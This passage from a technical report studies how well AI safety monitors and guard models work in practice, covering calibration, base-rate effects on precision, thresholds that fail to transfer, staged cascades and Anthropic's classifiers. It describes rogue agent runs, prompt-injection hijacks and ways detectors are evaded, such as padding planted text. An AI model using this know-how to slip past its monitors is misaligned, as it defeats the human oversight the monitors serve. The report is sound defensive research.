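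The standard deviation of an input's score across the 15 prompts averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were wrong most often on the inputs whose scores varied most. Only some prompts allowed an explanation after the letter, but 87% of the variation came from differences in wording between prompts that allowed the same form of answer.

The scores were also far too confident. With a typical prompt, a model's average confidence in its answers was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than its accuracy. On a measure that heavily penalizes confident errors, the scores from a typical prompt did worse than giving every input a score of 0.5.

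Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts beat the best single prompt on this measure in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging only three prompts gave about 60% of the improvement over a typical prompt. Averaging made the probabilities more accurate, but Weng and colleagues found that it didn't help at the strictest threshold, a false-positive rate of 1%. There, a single prompt chosen for that rate caught more unsafe inputs than the average did on both benchmarks.

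They also used training data from the first benchmark to set thresholds meant to give a false-positive rate of 5%. On that benchmark's test data, the rate was between 5.4% and 6.0%. On the second benchmark, it was between 16.2% and 17.4%, and recalibrating the scores on the first benchmark did not lower it.

Text monitors have similar problems. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reworded the instructions for four general language models on three safety benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the model's main type of error, either false alarms or missed harm, stayed the same. But the false-positive rate moved by as much as 48 percentage points, according to Weng and colleagues. Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". This reversed the main type of error in four cases, all with Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B.

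An operator who edits a monitor's prompt should therefore treat the result as a new monitor and set its threshold again.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

The usual measure of how far a monitor falls short of perfect calibration is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts predictions into groups by confidence, which here means the probability of the answer the model chose, and computes

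calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. If a monitor is 95% confident in a group of predictions and right about 80% of them, that group's gap is 15 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured this error on 12 public datasets for nine *guard models*, which are language models trained to act as monitors. The lowest average errors were 14.4 points on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4 points on replies, from MD-Judge. For several models, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, most predictions on one set of prompts had a confidence between 90% and 100%.

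Small cues can change these scores a lot. Llama Guard gave a prompt containing only the word "unsafe" an 82% probability of being unsafe, compared with about 25% for a blank prompt. Its scores for replies also depended partly on the preceding request. It gave a blank reply a 71% probability of being unsafe after a harmful request and 38% after a harmless one. In an output monitor, this could make a polite refusal of a dangerous request a hard negative.

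Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts to several guard models, a tenth of each prompt at a time. The scores of conventional guard models often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error was 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for the guard model Qwen3Guard. But LLaDA-Guard was slightly worse at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, so its better calibration didn't come from separating the two better.

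Hu also found that, for all six general models in the main test, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at showing which answers were likely to be wrong.

An average calibration error can also understate the error on harmless items, which matters most when harm is rare. Hu's test set was about half harmful, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items. The model's calibration error was 3 points on harmful items, 73 points on harmless ones, and about 37 overall. In traffic that is 99.99% harmless, the overall error would be close to 73 points if the harmless outputs resembled those in the test.

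The standard way to correct miscalibrated scores is *temperature scaling*, which divides every score's log-odds by a constant T. A value above 1 pulls scores away from 0 and 1. The best values for Hu's six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted T on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest and applied it to other datasets, which is closer to what an operator faces. Their gains were much smaller, and MD-Judge's error rose from 11.4 to 14.5 points. Temperature scaling doesn't change how outputs are ranked, so it can't improve recall at a given false-positive rate.

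### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor gives the wrong probabilities when the base rate changes. Suppose it was calibrated on data with a base rate of π₀ and gives an output the score s. By Bayes' theorem, the odds s/(1 − s) are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds in that data. Dividing by the old prior odds recovers the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the new ones gives

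corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If half of the calibration data was harmful, the old prior odds are 1 and don't affect the calculation. Lek and colleagues explicitly make this assumption when they turn LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability. The table shows what such a score means in the running example (arithmetic).

| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability of harm at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
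|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |
| 0.99999 | 91% |

On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts the same number, 9.21, from every score, so the ranking stays the same.

The correction works only if nothing but the base rate has changed, so harmful and harmless outputs must each look like their counterparts in the calibration data. The scores also have to be accurate at the extreme top of the scale, where overconfidence matters most. For OLMo-2-7B, the least overconfident of Hu's six models, the best value of T was 2.7. If that value holds at the top of the scale, a raw score of 0.9999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 30, and the probability of harm in the running example is 0.3% rather than 50%. The operator therefore has to fix the overconfidence before correcting for the base rate.

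It is hard to check whether one value of T holds for scores that high. In a balanced test set, only 1 in 10,000 outputs with a calibrated score of 0.9999 should be harmless. We would need about 10,000 outputs with that score to expect to see a single harmless one, and Hu's whole test set has about 1,400 items.

Another option is to train the monitor on data with a more realistic base rate. Chu and colleagues trained one version of TWGuard on prompts that were 7.18% unsafe and another on a balanced set. The first had a false-positive rate of 0.2% and a recall of 94.0%, compared with 0.9% and 96.2% for the second. A stricter threshold would have roughly the same effect, since a monitor trained on a smaller share of harmful examples gives lower scores. The first version also had about seven times as much training data. The test had only about 530 safe prompts, so the false-positive rates correspond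 to one and five false positives.

### Do the scores follow a bell curve?

Scores between 0 and 1 can't follow a bell curve if most of them are piled up at the two ends. Their log-odds might, and there is a simple way to check. If harmful and harmless scores have bell curves of equal spread, the same separation d should explain a monitor's recall at every false-positive rate. Solving the formulas for recall and the false-positive rate gives

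d = z(recall) − z(FPR)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the distribution below it. *Reasoning's Razor* reports recall at several false-positive rates, so one can calculate d at a lenient threshold and a strict one. The next table does this for Qwen2.5-32B on the five sets of model replies (arithmetic).

| Replies from | No reasoning: d at 15% FPR | No reasoning: d at 1% FPR | Reasoning: d at 15% FPR | Reasoning: d at 1% FPR |
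|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| WildGuard | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| XSTest | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Without reasoning, bell curves of equal width fit BeaverTails and SafeRLHF fairly well. They fit HarmBench badly because too many harmless replies have very high scores, which makes d fall as the threshold tightens. On WildGuard, d rises instead, which favors precision and would happen if the scores of harmful replies were more spread out than those of harmless ones.

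With reasoning, d falls sharply on three of the five sets. On HarmBench, extrapolating from this classifier's recall at a 15% false-positive rate, assuming equal bell curves, predicts a recall of 43% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the actual recall was 5%. This agrees with the study's plots for another model, QwQ-32B, in which the log-odds for both safe and unsafe texts had heavier tails with reasoning than without. Some of these datasets are small, so a few unusual harmless replies could change the figures at the 1% rate.

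A 2026 analysis reportedly found that logistic distributions fit monitor scores well at low false-positive rates. If so, no choice of threshold can raise precision above a certain limit.

Qwen2.5-32B's scores without reasoning give this idea mixed support. If the scores followed two logistic curves of equal spread, the odds of flagging a harmful text divided by the odds of flagging a harmless one would be the same at every threshold. ToxicChat prompts fit this very well, with a calculated ratio of about 100 at a false-positive rate of 5%, 110 at 3% and 106 at 1%. If that pattern continued, precision in the running example could never exceed about 1%. On WildGuard's prompts, however, the calculated ratio rises from 56 to 69 to 131, so a flag keeps becoming stronger evidence of harm as the threshold gets stricter.

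These figures stop at a false-positive rate of 1%, about a hundred times the rate that 50% precision requires in the running example. An operator can estimate some lower false-positive rates without labels, because nearly all traffic is harmless. At most 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs in a million are harmful, so the threshold that flags those 1,000 has a false-positive rate between 0.09% and 0.1%. But anywhere from none to all of the top 100 could be harmful, so someone has to read them to find the false-positive rate at that threshold.

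## Does precision measured on a benchmark hold in deployment?

Precision is usually higher on a benchmark than in deployment, because harmful outputs make up a much larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic. Arithmetic can correct for this difference in share, but no formula can correct for how the harmful and harmless outputs in deployment differ from those in the benchmark.

### Changing the base rate

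One can calculate precision at another base rate by putting that rate into the precision formula with the benchmark's recall and false-positive rate. If a paper reports only the precision and the base rate of its test set, one can convert the precision to odds, then divide by the test set's prior odds and multiply by the new ones, as the last section did with scores.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors that follow a coding agent step by step and flag runs in which it goes rogue, for example by copying out secrets or installing a backdoor. Their main monitor, a language model judge, flagged 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and 5.6% of 108 clean ones. They calculate that its precision would be 60% if 8.1% of runs were rogue. With the same flag rates, precision would fall to 1.7% if only 0.1% of runs were rogue (calculated for this report).

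The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in the researchers' larger collection, so it is not a measured rate. They call it conservative, but the higher failure rates they compare it with come mostly from other benchmarks. The next table shows the same calculation for three of their monitors. The researchers reported the precisions at 8.1% for the GPT-4.1-mini judge and the fixed rules, and the other precisions were calculated for this report.

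| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, half rogue | 8.1% rogue | 0.1% rogue | 0.01% rogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge using o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 99% | 89% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Judge using GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 847 fixed text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

On Felicia and colleagues' test set, the o4-mini judge raised 95 true flags and one false one, so their description of it as almost certainly correct when it raises a flag is true there. But if 1 run in 10,000 were rogue, about 99 out of 100 of its flags would be false.

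These figures also depend on what counts as a true flag. The benchmark counts a flag on a rogue run as correct even if the monitor raised it before the agent did anything wrong. The fixed rules flagged rogue runs five steps too early on average, so many of the flags counted as correct were false alarms about harmless steps. The GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged too early in only 7% of the rogue runs it caught.

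Like the correction for scores, both methods assume that only the base rate changes, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. This is true if someone adds more harmless cases of the same kind to the test set, but much less likely when a monitor moves from a benchmark to a product.

Few evaluations make even the simple correction. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or other anomalies in records of an agent's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some detectors.

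A benchmark's base rate can also affect which monitor looks best. *PreAct-Bench* showed monitors the early steps of an agent's plan, before anything openly unethical, and tested whether they could predict if the plan would end in an unethical act. On its balanced data, Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, 0.839 against 0.815. At an assumed base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B's precision was 35%, while GPT-5.4's was 100%. Their F1 scores at that base rate would be about 0.50 and 0.82 (our calculation).

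GPT-5.4 was more precise partly because it flagged fewer plans. It missed 31% of the unethical plans, compared with 14% for Gemma3-27B. The researchers required a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, which they considered lenient. None of the seven models in this comparison met both requirements.

### Which harmless cases?

A false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of harmless cases, so it changes when their proportions do. Abbasi and colleagues measured the size of this effect in detectors that check the record of a finished session for signs that an agent was hijacked. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a web page or an email.

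Their main tests used AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions. One detector was a logistic regression based on which tools the agent called and simple facts about its behavior, such as the number of calls and the length of the results. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. In testing, it had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

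Of the harmless sessions in the test set, 73% were ordinary and 27% were hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues recalculated precision for other mixes of the two, keeping the detector, the threshold and the 2% attack rate the same.

| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
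| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold with the mix of harmless sessions alone. Making hijacks about a third as common would have roughly the same effect (arithmetic).

The results for the GPT-4.1-mini judge in StepShield changed even more. On another set of runs, it flagged 36.4% of clean runs instead of 5.6%, and it caught only 62% of rogue runs. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, those rates imply a precision of 13% instead of 60%. The fixed rules' false-positive rate fell from 77.8% to 18.6% on this set, below the judge's. Felicia and colleagues say the researchers used the same templates to write these runs and to develop the rules, which made the clean runs artificially easy for the rules and hard for the judge. The shared templates explain the rules' improvement well, but it's less clear why they would make the judge so much worse.

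A benchmark with many hard negatives can understate a classifier's precision in deployment. *SITO* tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The service wrongly flagged 10 of 171 harmless messages that were edited versions of harmful ones, and 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the other 358 harmless messages, which included warnings about scams, accounts of past incidents and everyday chat. The service's false-positive rate would probably be lower on a platform with mostly everyday chat, but it could be higher on one where people mainly discuss money, dating or games.

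### New tools and new benchmarks

Changing the mix of harmless cases leaves the kinds of cases the same. Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors on sessions unlike the detectors' training data. They first simulated tools absent from that data by hiding the names of some tools during testing.

When every tool was familiar, a recurrent neural network that read the sequence of tool calls ranked sessions best, with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.879 for the logistic regression and 0.830 for a simpler version that ignored tool names. Hiding all the names reversed the order. The network fell to 0.674 and the logistic regression to 0.787, while the version that ignored names stayed at 0.830. The order changed when roughly half the calls used unfamiliar tools. The network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

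The network had a code for "unknown tool", but the code never appeared in training, so the network didn't learn how to handle it. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training mostly fixed this. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% regardless of how many names were hidden in testing, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794.

This training method didn't prevent detectors from failing on a new benchmark. The researchers tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, another benchmark of hijacked agents. None ranked the sessions better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, even though one of them, a classifier of the session's full text, had reached 0.999 on AgentDrift. At its old threshold, the logistic regression flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones. Because these rates are nearly equal, its precision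 would be about the same as the base rate of hijacked sessions.

The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 on the AgentDojo sessions when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, so the sessions weren't too difficult in themselves. The text classifier seems to have learned how each benchmark was made instead of how a hijacked agent behaves. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, a rule that looked for five fixed phrases used by the attacks reached an AUROC of 0.998.

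Detectors may also rely on details that an attacker can change. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tended to contain shorter tool results. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text lowered the logistic regression's recall from 77.1% to 3.3% and the network's to zero. The researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that wasn't trained on either benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With an open Llama model, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But its normal decision rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, so its precision would be only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision at the same attack rate would be 32% on AgentDojo but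 5.4% on AgentDrift, where the monitor flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions.

AlignmentCheck may transfer better because it checks whether actions serve the user, which is closer to what hijacking means. Abbasi and colleagues find this plausible but say their experiment can't establish it. Meta had also evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the monitor's result there may overstate its performance.

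The study tested transfer in one direction between one pair of benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, labels and how the sessions were produced, so the study can't show which difference caused the failure. The AgentDojo test had only 392 harmless sessions, and one model produced 81% of the hijacked ones. The researchers trained their own detectors, including one rebuilt from a published design, so the results don't show that the eleven audited detectors would fail in the same way. The evidence is strong that a near-perfect benchmark score can fail to transfer, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

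### Thresholds that don't transfer

Even if a monitor still ranks cases well, its old threshold may be wrong. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors converted each step's text into numbers with a general language encoder. When they left a whole field of work, such as coding or medicine, out of the training data, the detector still ranked that field's sessions well, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the five fields. In the other two, recall fell from 79.6% to 34.5% and 62.0%.

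At a 2% attack rate, this detector's precision would have been above 90% in the original test. With a false-positive rate of 10.6%, it works out to at most 16%, even with perfect recall. The AUROC alone would not have shown most of that drop.

An operator without labels can reset the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of local traffic as it did in testing. This limits the number of alerts, but it doesn't make the monitor better at ranking harmful sessions above harmless ones. When Abbasi and colleagues reset the threshold using 200 unlabeled sessions, the logistic regression's average false-positive rate in the new fields fell from as much as 72% to between 22% and 31%. But with a 2% attack rate, the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

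Prompt classifiers have similar problems. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors that read a language model's activations before it answers. All ranked familiar kinds of prompt almost perfectly but did much worse on reworded ones. At its published threshold, a monitor called Latent Guard was little better than chance at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when both had the same jailbreak-style wrapping.

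A threshold that suits one kind of harmless prompt can also be far too low for another. Mishra and colleagues set one probe's threshold using harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The probe then flagged 59% of harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping. They recommend choosing thresholds on difficult harmless data. But if such prompts are uncommon in real traffic, the threshold may be higher than necessary, causing the probe to miss more harm.

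A threshold can also go out of date because the supplier changes the monitor. *SITO* reports that new releases of the service came out almost daily during the study. One new release caught 94.3% of harmful messages, up from 90.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.6%. At a base rate of 1%, that would lower precision from 36% to 28% (arithmetic). The later run also told the service the source of most messages, but the false-positive rate rose even for messages sent exactly as before. Even without a new release, 3.2% of messages got a different decision in at least one of three identical runs.

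### Proving that false alarms are rare

A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. When rates are small, Gao's formula for setting a threshold simplifies to a rule for the highest rate p that a test on n independent harmless outputs can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The next table shows how low precision could still be in the running example after a test with no false alarms. The calculation assumes perfect recall.

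| Harmless outputs tested, no false alarms | False-positive rate could be up to | Precision could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 91% |

The hijacked-agent study's text classifier raised no false alarms on AgentDrift's 825 harmless test sessions, but with a sample that size, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. From that limit, we can calculate that its precision is at least 77% when 2% of sessions are attacks, but could be as low as 2% in the running example.

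*SITO* gives similar bounds for the commercial service's six English categories. For fraud in which a victim is tricked into sending a payment, the service flagged no harmless messages, so its observed precision was 100%. But the test had fewer than 120 harmless messages in that category, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%, the upper end of a two-sided interval. After also allowing for uncertainty in recall, the lower bound on precision is 19.5% at a base rate of 1%, 55.7% at 5% and 72.7% at 10%. For social engineering, where the service wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless messages, the lower bounds at the same base rates are 8.3%, 32.1% and 49.9%.

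These bounds cover only sampling error. Language models wrote all the test messages, and only one person reviewed the labels. The service caught 93.6% and 89.5% of harmful messages written by the two main models, but only 19 of 28 written by a third. The company that paid for the study was working for the service's vendor, although the author says the vendor had no editorial control.

A monitor that meets a strict false-positive limit can easily fail the test for it. Suppose an operator requires a false-positive rate below 0.001% and tests the monitor on 300,000 harmless outputs, allowing no false alarms. A monitor with a true rate of 0.0005%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. If the operator allows one false alarm, the test needs about 474,000 outputs to give the same 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

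The outputs must also be independent. If a developer generates 300 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, the monitor may make the same mistake on every reply to a given prompt. In that case, the test provides little more information about rare mistakes than a test of 1,000 outputs would.

Wrong labels make very low rates harder still to measure. If a share e of the test's supposedly harmless outputs are really harmful, a monitor that correctly flags them appears to raise false alarms. The measured false-positive rate is then roughly

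true false-positive rate + e × recall

If one output in 1,000 has such a labeling error, a monitor with 95% recall and no false alarms would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.095%. Its calculated precision in the running example would then be about 9% instead of 100%. Checking the label of every flagged "harmless" output removes most of this error, but some outputs may be too ambiguous for people to agree on a label.

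The test takes less work on live traffic because the operator doesn't need to label all the outputs in advance. In the running example, about 30 of 300,000 outputs would be harmful. A monitor with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001% would raise about 28 true flags and 3 false ones. Reviewers would have to read only those 31 outputs to learn about the monitor's precision and false-positive rate on real traffic, though they would not learn its recall.

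### Should one report the area under the precision–recall curve?

AUROC is a poor guide to precision when harm is rare, so many researchers prefer the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that plots of precision against recall are more informative than ROC plots for imbalanced data. In 2024, McDermott and colleagues questioned the general preference for AUPRC on such data. Abbasi and colleagues report both measures because of that criticism.

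AUPRC depends on the base rate, so values from test sets with different shares of harm aren't comparable. The logistic regression on AgentDrift has an AUPRC of 0.523 if 10% of sessions are hijacked, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. These values were calculated with a method by Siblini and colleagues, which recomputes precision at a chosen base rate before averaging it. Classifiers can be compared fairly this way if everyone uses the same base rate.

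AUPRC also averages over thresholds that an operator may never use. At a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck with the Llama model had an AUPRC of 0.089 on AgentDrift, compared with 0.232 for the logistic regression. But at the thresholds meant to catch 80% of attacks, both caught about 77%, and AlignmentCheck's precision was about the same or slightly higher (8.3% against 7.6%). The logistic regression's advantage comes from stricter thresholds, where it catches fewer attacks with higher precision, so it wouldn't help an operator who needs high recall.

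AUPRC at a realistic base rate is useful for comparing monitors before the operator has chosen a threshold. After that, precision and recall at the chosen threshold are more informative.

### What should an evaluation report?

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors that read records of an agent's actions:

1. Report AUROC, AUPRC adjusted to stated base rates, and precision at a fixed threshold, with confidence intervals.
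2. Describe the mix of harmless cases behind each precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the recall for each type of attack.
3. State how many of the tool calls in the test involve tools from the training data, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Choose thresholds without using the test data, and show how they perform on every test set.
5. Include a simple text classifier to reveal whether superficial clues are enough to solve the benchmark, and try changing any clues that an attacker controls.
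6. When testing a detector on a new benchmark, also train one on that benchmark, to check that the task is possible there.
7. Test released monitors in the same way, using their normal decision rules.

Most of this also applies to monitors of single outputs. An evaluation should name the exact version of the monitor and give the counts behind its percentages, because 0% false positives on 100 harmless outputs is much weaker evidence than 0% on 300,000.

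Suppose an evaluation reports that a monitor flagged 412 of 500 harmful outputs, 1 of 150,000 ordinary harmless outputs and 6 of 50,000 hard negatives. A reader who expects 1 in 10,000 outputs to be harmful can calculate a precision of about 70% for the evaluation's mix of harmless outputs. Precision would be about 92% if all the harmless outputs were ordinary, and about 41% if all were hard negatives. The 92% figure is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. At 95% confidence, the false-positive rate on ordinary outputs could be as high as 0.003%, which would lower that precision to about 72%.

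## How much do staged checks and human review help?

An operator doesn't have to act on the flag of a single monitor. A cheap monitor can screen everything, and a better one, or a person, can check what it flags. A *cascade* is a sequence of this kind, in which each later classifier sees only what the earlier one flagged. It can raise precision a great deal if the later stages don't repeat the earlier ones' mistakes. (Figures for the running example again come from arithmetic.)

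### Updating twice

Suppose the first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Of the million outputs, it escalates 95 harmful and 49,995 harmless ones to the second stage. Its precision is only 0.19%, but nobody blocks or reports anything based on these flags alone. Harmful outputs are about 19 times as common in the set the second stage checks as in the original million.

If the second stage has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it flags about 85 of the 95 harmful outputs and 50 of the harmless ones, so precision is 63%. Run on all the traffic by itself, the same classifier would have a precision of 8%. In odds form, the calculation is

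posterior odds = prior odds × TPR₁/FPR₁ × TPR₂/FPR₂

which gives 1/9,999 × 19 × 900, or about 1.7 to 1. The second stage's rates have to be its rates on outputs that the first stage escalated.

This cascade flags exactly the outputs that both classifiers would flag, so its precision is the same as running both on every output and requiring both to flag it. Running them in sequence saves money because the second stage reads only 5% of the traffic.

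If the second stage wrongly flags 2% of the harmless outputs that the first stage escalates, there are 1,000 false flags instead of 50, and precision is 8%. An operator could easily overlook this problem, because the same second stage might have a false-positive rate of only 0.1% on ordinary traffic, which is about 1,000 false flags per million outputs. If the first stage escalates every one of those outputs, it removes none of the false flags, and the second stage's false-positive rate on escalated traffic is 2%. The cascade then takes less compute than the second stage alone but is no more precise.

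A cascade of this kind also can't recover what the first stage missed, so the first threshold has to be lenient. If the scores of harmful and harmless outputs form two equally wide bell curves 3 standard deviations apart, a first stage that catches 95% of harmful outputs escalates about 9% of the traffic. To catch 99%, it has to escalate 25%.

### Hard cases reach the second stage

Google's tests of monitors for Gemini suggest how much worse a second stage might do on escalated cases than on ordinary ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts, not outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of hard negatives, such as a question about how a well-known breach happened. The activation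 probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of the ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of the hard negatives.

Suppose that a probe and then Flash, with these error rates, check the outputs in the running example. Assume that 1% of harmless outputs are hard negatives and that the two monitors' errors are independent within each kind of output. The probe escalates about 6,930 ordinary harmless outputs and 670 hard negatives to Flash, which wrongly flags 21 of the ordinary ones and 95 of the hard negatives.

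Hard negatives are 1% of the harmless traffic but 82% of the final false flags. Flash's false-positive rate is 0.44% on all harmless outputs and 1.5% on the escalated ones. Precision is 42%, whereas calculating it from the overall rates would give 72%.

A first stage that sorts by topic would concentrate hard negatives even more. OpenAI has described such a system, in which a fast classifier selects content related to biology and a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Nearly every harmless text that reaches the second stage is then about biology.

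Kramár and colleagues designed their cascade differently. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends only those in between to a language model. In one setting, it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, and the error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably by sending it fewer than 8% of prompts. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

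"Error" here is a weighted average of false alarms and misses on several test sets. A false alarm on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a miss and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean higher precision. In this design, the probe flags prompts above the upper threshold without a second check, so that threshold would have to be very strict to keep precision high when harm is rare.

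### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for a cascade that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The cascade classifies *exchanges*, meaning the user's prompt and the reply so far.

The first design used a single language model to check every exchange, which took 50% more computing than the previous generation of classifiers. The next design put a smaller model in front of a newer version of the large one. The small model used a third as much computing and escalated about 10% of traffic to the large one. This cut total computing by a factor of 5.4, but the newer large model alone accounted for a factor of 3. The small model made up about 77% of the remaining computing because it still had to read everything.

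The final system replaces the small model with a probe, which costs almost nothing because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. It works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange as the model writes, averaging over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
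3. The system adds the two scores, on the log-odds scale, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This combined score decides whether to refuse.

Adding the probe's score to the classifier's keeps information that a plain cascade discards. An exchange that barely exceeded the probe's threshold needs a higher classifier score to be flagged than one that exceeded it by a wide margin.

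In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues set each option to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the gain didn't come from flagging more. The probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, which explains the gain in recall. Precision depends on how correlated the errors are on harmless exchanges, which this test didn't measure. The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so many of those requests probably reach the second stage.

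Anthropic then ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

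The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% refusal rate Anthropic reported for its first classifiers in 2025, a drop of 87%. The cascade may not account for most of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The last column of the table uses a limit on precision explained below.

| System | Computing (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Highest possible precision if 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful |
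|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 14% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 26% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 20% |

The final system refuses slightly more requests than the two before it, but its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run. It may also be harder to defeat. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable, attackers would still find at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

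### A refusal rate is not a precision

A refusal rate is a flag rate, so it counts correct and mistaken refusals together. But it does limit precision, because the number of correct flags can't exceed the number of harmful exchanges:

precision ≤ base rate / flag rate

The system refuses 500 of every million exchanges. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, that million contains 100 harmful ones. Even if the system catches all 100, the other 400 refusals are mistakes, so precision is at most 20%. With 90% recall, it would be 18%. If only 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, precision can't exceed 2%. Once 1 in 2,000 is harmful, the refusal rate no longer limits precision, because every refusal could be correct.

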